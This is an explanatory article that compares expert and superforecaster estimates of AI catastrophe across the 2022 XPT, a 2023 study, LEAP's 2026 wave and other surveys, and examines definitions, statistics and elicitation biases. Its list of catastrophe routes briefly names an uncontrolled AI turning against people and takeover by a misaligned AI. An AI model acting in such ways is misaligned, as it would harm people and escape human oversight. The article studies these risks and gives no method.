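The experts' median estimate of the risk is roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, which matches FRI's summary, but more than 12 times higher for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only an assistant in 2030, so it is hard to see how it could have killed more than 800 million people by then.

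The experts' median risk by 2100 is only 2% in the slow scenario, which is surprisingly low if slow progress only postpones the danger. With a 20-year delay, for example, the risk by 2100 would equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2080, which is about 8% if the risk grows evenly between 2050 and 2100.

So the experts seem to think that slow AI progress until 2030 would remove most of the danger, perhaps because society would have more time to prepare. But slow progress would also suggest that AI is harder to build than people thought, and so extremely powerful AI may not arrive this century. Someone who thought this might give a low estimate for the slow scenario without believing that deliberately slowing AI down would reduce the risk as much. FRI claims only that the scenarios "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

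### The reasons forecasters gave

Forecasters with high estimates and those with low estimates agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards first, much as the skeptics in the 2023 study had argued.

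Forecasters described routes to catastrophe including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an uncontrolled AI that turns against people. Several of these don't require an AI with goals of its own. One of the less worried participants thought that deaths on this scale would probably depend on human decisions, with AI playing at most a supporting role.

FRI also asked about catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts that risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. FRI then divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

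These numbers give a rough idea of how experts expect rapid AI progress to affect other dangers. In the slow scenario, AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is about 7% and other causes account for roughly five percentage points. Other causes also account for five points in the rapid scenario. The typical expert apparently doesn't expect advanced AI to make the world much safer from pandemics or nuclear war, even though AI in the rapid scenario is developing cures for cancer. The calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it can show only the general pattern.

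The share of risk that forecasters attribute to AI also depends on what they count as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. For example, if AI helps to run military command systems, one forecaster might count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe and another might not. Those who attributed less of the risk to AI saw the older dangers as substantial on their own. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how to classify a disaster rather than how likely it is.

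### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 also covered a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the 25% by each group's overall probability of such an event gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

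The superforecasters thought a major AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than the experts did, so their low estimates of catastrophe can't come from a general belief that AI is safe or that people will prevent every accident. They disagree with the experts about how bad things would get. Any catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as a major disaster, so dividing the chance of a catastrophe by the chance of a major disaster gives the implied chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if a major disaster happens by then. That chance is about one in 31 for the experts (2% divided by 62%) and about one in 80 for the superforecasters (0.88% divided by 70%).

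Both fractions are small because a catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the smaller event requires. A single airliner crash could meet the smaller event's threshold for deaths, though its threshold for damage is much harder to reach. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled nearly $21 billion. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, largely because deepfakes and personalized messages make fraud easier.

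Forecasts like these test the panel better than forecasts of catastrophe do. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that no validated method produces estimates of existential risk from AI, and that governments shouldn't base costly policies on numbers nobody can justify to the public. Narayanan doesn't object to forecasting in general, though. He advises LEAP and calls it extremely valuable.

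Wave 9 contains both kinds of forecast. FRI can compare the cybercrime estimates with the FBI's figures every year, and a major AI accident could settle the smaller-harm question well before 2050. Accurate forecasts on those questions would be a reason to trust the panelists on accidents and fraud. Like the XPT's short-run scores, though, they would be only weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophe.

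### Will governments step in?

The argument that smaller disasters will lead to safeguards depends on governments acting in time. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

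Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use a model after its release.

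Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count, because the models were already public. Still, the order shows that a government can restrict an advanced model at short notice, which gives some support to the less worried forecasters. Governments could also become a danger themselves. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today (China and Russia). Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

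### After the Hugging Face attack

All the Wave 9 forecasts predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. FRI announced that the next wave would be about the benefits of AI, and it has not published a repeat of the catastrophe question, so nobody knows whether the attack changed the panelists' estimates.

Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, could be updated more quickly after such events because its forecasters are AI systems. According to *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), it forecasts AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the death of 10% of humanity. The smaller disasters are common enough to observe, and may reveal something about the larger ones. In the autumn of 2026, the systems' forecasts for the largest kind were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The LEAP experts' medians of 0.3% and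 2% are consistent with those forecasts. But the systems may have been trained on FRI's earlier results, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

Since the attack, people's views on AI policy have been easier to find than their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers who responded to a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is, because one person might favor a slowdown if the risk were 1% and another only if it were 20%.

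### A panel with much higher numbers

A study published in June 2026 seems at first to contradict LEAP. For it, MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody took further precautions, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). With cost-effective precautions, five were still above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that these estimates were for 2030; the LEAP experts' median for that year was 0.3%.

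Most of the difference comes from the definition of a catastrophe. This study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as severe damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold for deaths is more than 800 times as high, and in this study an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. The five risks that stayed above 10% included environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", and it isn't obvious how AI could kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 through either of these.

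The researchers warned against combining the 18 risks into one figure, because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same few events, it could be as low as 10%. The lower end of that range would be compatible with the LEAP experts' implied 16% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2031.

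The format may also have raised the numbers. The experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone who had no idea and divided it evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. This lets them correct mistakes and reduces the pressure to conform, but it doesn't remove any effect of the scale. The experts also specialized in assessing AI risk, unlike many of LEAP's.

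### The people who worry most

A survey in February 2026 reached people much like the concerned participants in the 2023 study, whom no panel since 2025 has brought back. It went to attendees of the Centre for Effective Altruism's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave a probability of 70% or more.

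The median is close to the concerned group's final estimate of 20% in the 2023 study, but it covers a broader outcome, because the 2023 study did not count disempowerment alone. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and expected most of the danger to come from disempowerment. Another would not count a loss of direct control as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

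The same ambiguity affects surveys of the wider field. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers on the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more.

The summit survey's respondents were not a representative sample of people who study AI risk, partly because people who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe are also unlikely to become leaders in preventing one. Critics complained that the organizers had invited people from one intellectual circle and encouraged them to read that circle's memos before the meeting. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading much of the material, but accepted that the group leaned toward a particular set of views.

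The attendees expected advanced AI much sooner than LEAP's experts did. The median attendee thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033, and AGI in this survey had to be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The LEAP experts' median year was 2050 for AI that only had to do non-physical work, and that estimate assumed such AI would arrive before 2100.

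But differences in expected AGI dates explained little of the attendees' disagreement about risk. The correlation between their AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25, so timing accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Two attendees who expected AGI in 2033 could still disagree widely about whether humanity would survive it or keep control.

The attendees also worried about people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. When asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 chose this danger. On average, the attendees favored slightly less effort on takeover by a misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. A superforecaster who doubts that AI will turn against humanity might share much of the attendees' concern about dictatorship and still give a very low estimate of AI catastrophe.

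## Can the estimates of 2022, 2023 and 2026 be compared?

Only some of the estimates can be compared. The best match is between the XPT's 2022 estimates of AI catastrophe and those from LEAP's ninth wave in 2026, because FRI used the same definition and end date for both. The experts' median estimate for the risk by 2100 was 12% in the XPT and 5% in LEAP, while the superforecasters' was 2.13% and 2.4%. But LEAP's experts were a different group, and FRI chose them differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that any expert became less worried. The 2023 estimates can't be compared directly with the others, because FRI picked that study's participants for their very high or very low estimates.

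### The three studies side by side

| Study | Outcome caused by AI | By | Condition | More worried group | Median | Less worried group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | None | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% |
| XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | 30 AI experts | 12% | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% |
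| XPT, 2022 | Population falls below 5,000 | 2100 | None | 29 AI experts | 3% | 88 superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Survey after the XPT | Population falls below 5,000 | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 21 to 23 AI experts | 6% | 78 superforecasters | 1% |
| 2023 study | Over 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | 11 concerned | 32% | 11 skeptics | 1% |
| 2023 study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | None | 11 concerned | 20% | 11 skeptics | 0.12% |
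| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | None | Experts (panel of 339) | 0.3% | Superforecasters (panel of 60) | 0.1% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | Experts (panel of 339) | 5% | Superforecasters (panel of 60) | 2.4% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | Experts (panel of 339) | 2% | | |
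| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Experts (panel of 339) | 10% | | |

The table gives the size of the LEAP panel in November 2025, but not every panelist answers every wave. The unconditional LEAP medians come from press coverage, and the other two come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

The XPT experts' 12% is best compared with LEAP's 5%, not with the LEAP experts' 10%, which assumes rapid AI progress. The XPT's experts made no such assumption, so their estimates allowed for both fast and slow progress. The 5% is second-hand, but FRI's own figures also suggest an expert estimate below 12%. A forecaster's overall estimate is a weighted average of their estimates for slow, moderate and rapid progress, so it can't exceed the highest of the three. If rapid progress is the most dangerous case, a panelist who puts the risk at 10%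 in that case must put it at 10% or less overall. This limit doesn't hold exactly for medians, but it makes an overall median as high as 12% unlikely.

Later surveys also cover less time before the same end date. This hardly matters for 2100, since at a constant yearly risk, 12% over the 78 years from 2022 equals 11.4% over the 74 years from 2026. It matters much more for 2030, because the XPT closed about eight years before the end of that year and Wave 9 only about four and a half. The experts' median for 2030 was slightly lower in LEAP than in the XPT, but the implied risk per remaining year was about 50% higher (0.066% instead of 0.043%). The superforecasters' median was ten times higher in LEAP, and their implied risk per remaining year was about 18 times higher. LEAP's experts therefore look less worried than the XPT's about the rest of the century but somewhat more worried about the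 next few years.

The 2023 study's estimates are not closely comparable with those from 2022 or 2026. The gap between the XPT experts' 3% and the concerned group's initial 25%, given about six months later, mostly reflects whom FRI invited. The 2023 study also counted unrecoverable collapse, which could leave hundreds of thousands of people alive.

Forecasters may not have kept to the definitions, either. To reduce a population of eight billion to 5,000, AI would have to kill 99.99994% of people. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo guessed that many forecasters had pictured losses of 99% to 99.99%, leaving 800,000 to 80 million survivors. He suggested asking about several levels of survival between 90% of humanity and 5,000 people. If he is right, the XPT's extinction estimates are too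 high for the outcome FRI defined, and they are closer in meaning to the 2023 estimates than the definitions suggest.

People who cite the estimates can also mix up the definitions. For example, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduces the 2023 medians as estimates of existential catastrophe but later calls the concerned group's 25% a probability of extinction.

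### How much did the 2023 gap shrink?

The gap shrank by 20%, 33% or 8%, depending on the measure. The 8% is the drop when the gap is measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1 to 3. With base-10 logarithms, a difference of 1 in log odds means that one person's odds are ten times another's.

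These figures are arithmetic on the group medians, not results that FRI published:

| | Start | End | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | |
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| **Gap in percentage points** | 25 − 0.10 = 24.9 | 20 − 0.12 = 19.9 | −20% |
| **Ratio** | 25 ÷ 0.10 = 250 | 20 ÷ 0.12 = 167 | −33% |
| Concerned log odds | log(0.25 ÷ 0.75) = −0.477 | log(0.20 ÷ 0.80) = −0.602 | |
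| Skeptics' log odds | log(0.001 ÷ 0.999) = −3.000 | log(0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) = −2.920 | |
| **Gap in log odds** | 2.52 | 2.32 | −8% |

The ratio between the groups' estimates fell by a third, from 250 to 167, which is a little over half of one halving. It would take about eight halvings to bring the ratio from 250 down to 1, where the groups would agree. The change is therefore much smaller when measured in log odds, a scale on which each halving counts equally.

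Log odds also show how much evidence separates the two groups. The likelihood ratio of the evidence a typical skeptic would need to reach the concerned group's median fell from 333 to 208. Two months of argument and news therefore narrowed the gap as much as a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would have.

The choice of measure also affects which group seems to have moved. In percentage points, nearly all the narrowing came from the concerned group, but in log odds, one skeptic's small revision accounts for almost 40% of it.

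The same arithmetic gives these results for the other comparisons:

| Gap | Percentage points | Ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, from the start to the end of the XPT | −52% | −34% | −18% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, from the start to the end of the 2023 study | −20% | −33% | −8% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, from the XPT to LEAP | −74% | −63% | −59% |

The gap narrowed equally in the XPT and the 2023 study when measured as a ratio, but more than twice as much in the XPT by the other two measures. The gap between experts and superforecasters is much smaller in LEAP than in the XPT by every measure, so the choice of measure can't explain that difference. It might be due to which experts each study chose.

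### Who counts as an expert?

The XPT's experts volunteered for months of work on existential risk, and many already cared about the subject. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

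These percentages cover all 80 experts, including specialists in nuclear weapons and climate, so they could be higher or lower for the AI experts alone. Going to a meetup is also a weak tie, and some people may have gone because they were already worried about AI. Still, the XPT's experts were probably more worried than a random sample of AI specialists. One reader suggested that personality added to this, because superforecasters were used to long tournaments, but experts willing to spend four months on one may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

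The concerned group's median in 2023 is even weaker evidence of what AI experts in general believe, because FRI looked for people with high estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found them through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism community.

LEAP's definition of an expert is much broader and includes economists and AI industry staff. An economist who studies AI's effect on wages is an expert on an important part of the subject but may never have thought much about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

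A change in the mix of experts could lower the median from 12% to 5% without anyone changing their mind. Suppose every expert is either worried and says 12%, or calmer and says 5%. If the worried share of the panel fell from 60% to 40%, the median would drop from 12% to 5%, but the average would fall only from 9.2% to 7.8%. Real opinions are more spread out, but a median can still move a long way when different people are near the middle.

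Some evidence weighs against this explanation. In LEAP's first three waves, experts from different fields gave similar forecasts, so replacing some economists with computer scientists might not change the median much. But those forecasts were about AI progress, and people in the XPT agreed fairly well about progress while disagreeing about catastrophe. The comparison by field also doesn't separate people who work on existential risk from everyone else.

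The superforecasters' median for 2100 rose slightly over the same four years. If the news in that period had been reassuring, their estimate should probably have fallen too. A different panel therefore seems the more likely explanation for much of the drop in the experts' estimate, though the news may have reassured only the experts, whose estimate started higher and had further to fall. FRI could test this by putting the Wave 9 question to the XPT's original AI experts, or by reporting the answers of LEAP's AI risk specialists separately.

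### Percentages or odds

How FRI asks a question can affect the answers more than whom it asks. As part of the XPT project, FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When FRI asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of AI extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both answers fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

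FRI then asked the same people for odds, and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for AI extinction dropped by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause dropped by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million.

FRI had changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The examples clearly had some effect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The low answers may therefore be no more accurate than the high ones. The experiment mainly shows that many people have no stable number in mind and use whatever scale they are given.

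Karger gave another example of how loosely people use these numbers. An interviewer for a *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, she called herself an optimist and then said "maybe like 15%".

By September 2024, FRI had not run the same experiment on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect, because the experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. A thousandfold drop, for example, would be hundreds of times smaller than the public's drop but would still lower the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.003%.

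The answer format could change the gap between the two groups' estimates without changing the ratio. Suppose answering in percentages led everyone in the XPT to give estimates ten times too high. The experts' corrected estimate of AI catastrophe would be 1.2% and the superforecasters' 0.213%. The ratio would still be 5.6, but the gap would be about one percentage point instead of ten. If the format affected one group more than the other, the ratio would be wrong as well.

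### The 5% figures in the briefing

The XPT gave participants background material on each question, including earlier forecasts. One reader listed the seven earlier forecasts of AI risk: 5%, one in ten, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four were 5%, and the reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure because of anchoring, the tendency to give an answer near a number one has just seen.

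The timing fits anchoring fairly well, because the AI experts' opening median for extinction by 2100 was 6%. But their median then fell to 3%, so any anchoring didn't keep it at 6%. The superforecasters had the same material and began at 0.5%. Anchoring can explain the gap only if the superforecasters resisted it better, as the reader thought they had, or if the experts gave the earlier forecasts more weight for other reasons. Many of the experts may have known and agreed with those forecasts before the tournament.

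The earlier forecasts might also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, thought others had taken Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate as the most pessimistic respectable view and hadn't wanted to seem crazier. To measure either effect, FRI would need to randomly assign participants to see different lists of earlier forecasts, or none.

### Can anyone judge very small probabilities?

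According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, people often treat a tiny probability as zero in ordinary life but tend to exaggerate it when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction makes people think about such a probability, so asking the question could raise their estimates.

Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger one. FRI therefore planned to test whether skilled forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

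Stan Pinsent, another reader, proposed asking people for the order of magnitude first and then the exact figure. He also suggested showing them what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts the extinction risk from all biological threats at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% might reconsider after seeing that this attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. Pinsent expected people to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse. If he is right, the lowest estimates in these studies are more likely to be too high than too low.

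### What the reviewers criticized

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released two evaluations of the XPT report three days apart in the summer of 2024. The first was *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the reviewers' comments with the version of the paper published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The resulting *Deep Analysis* is labeled as unverified, so its account of the reviews should be read with some caution.

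According to that comparison, the reviewers criticized the lack of training for participants and several parts of the statistics. They thought the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, that FRI should have estimated how much the forecasts depended on one another, and that its methods of combining forecasts weren't appropriate. They also raised questions about the choice of experts, the effect of showing earlier forecasts, and bias from participants dropping out.

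The complaint about confidence intervals matters especially when comparing studies. FRI calculated the intervals by resampling the participants, which shows how much a median might change with a different sample of similar people. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the interval was only two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. But changing the format moved the public's median by a factor of 750,000. A narrow interval can therefore give a false impression of precision, because it leaves out the effect of format, which is the largest source of doubt.

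The journal version added a discussion of anonymity. After the first stage, XPT participants could see one another's forecasts and often knew who had made them. Karger and colleagues concede that this may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds if they haven't committed themselves in public. According to the comparison, the journal version has no new statistical tests and discusses dropout less than before, and the journal's own reviewers were probably behind most of the changes.

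### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn makes a more basic objection, that a single probability is the wrong answer to a question about something nobody understands. He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How likely is a star? You could reasonably give any of three answers:

- **1 in 6**, because you know of only one star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favor.
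- **4 in 6**, because only two sides definitely have no star. He calls this Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against.
- **1 in 3**, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. This is an ordinary estimate of probability.

The roll is random, but the blank spaces in your knowledge are not. Lohn thinks ignorance is much the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe. He would record each expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The concerned group's 25% could then mean very different things:

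| | Will happen | Won't happen | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who claims to know the odds | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| An expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Both rows give a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence is in favor. But the second expert is mostly saying that the catastrophe is possible and that hardly anything is known about it.

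Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement over AI risk is about words, and his method shows how that could happen. A skeptic could be as ignorant as the second expert, with 0.000004 for the catastrophe, 0.003996 against it and 0.996 for ignorance. The skeptic's probability would be 0.1%, and the expert's is 250 times higher. Yet both would call the catastrophe more than 99% plausible and say that they have almost no evidence either way.

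We can't tell whether FRI's participants were like this, because a single probability doesn't reveal the other numbers. The skeptics' written reasons suggest that many of them thought they had real evidence against extinction by 2100, such as humanity's long survival and the difficulty of reaching remote places. Lohn's approach also needs three subjective numbers where FRI asked for one, and people who can't answer one question consistently may not do better with three. But it does make people say how much they are guessing. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a danger and how strong it is against.

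### Why use numbers at all?

Vague words would discard information without removing these problems. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College and his colleagues, found that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into broad categories made them less accurate. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that precision helped most with very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a great deal for policy.

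This is good evidence that skilled forecasters can tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk when the events are fairly ordinary and the outcomes are soon known, but much weaker evidence that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk of human extinction from a 0.12% risk. The large differences in FRI's studies are therefore more informative than the small changes.

Karger thinks people can use the estimates without deciding which group is right. He suggests doing a calculation with each group's number and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth. Based on the XPT medians, that is a reduction of 0.038 percentage points by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.3 points by the experts'. If society would accept the measure's cost for a reduction of 0.01 points, both estimates support it. If society would require 0.1 points, only the experts' estimate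 does, so the decision depends on the unresolved disagreement between the groups.

For some participants, even very large differences in the estimated risk wouldn't change policy decisions. One 2023 skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, because both risks were far too high.
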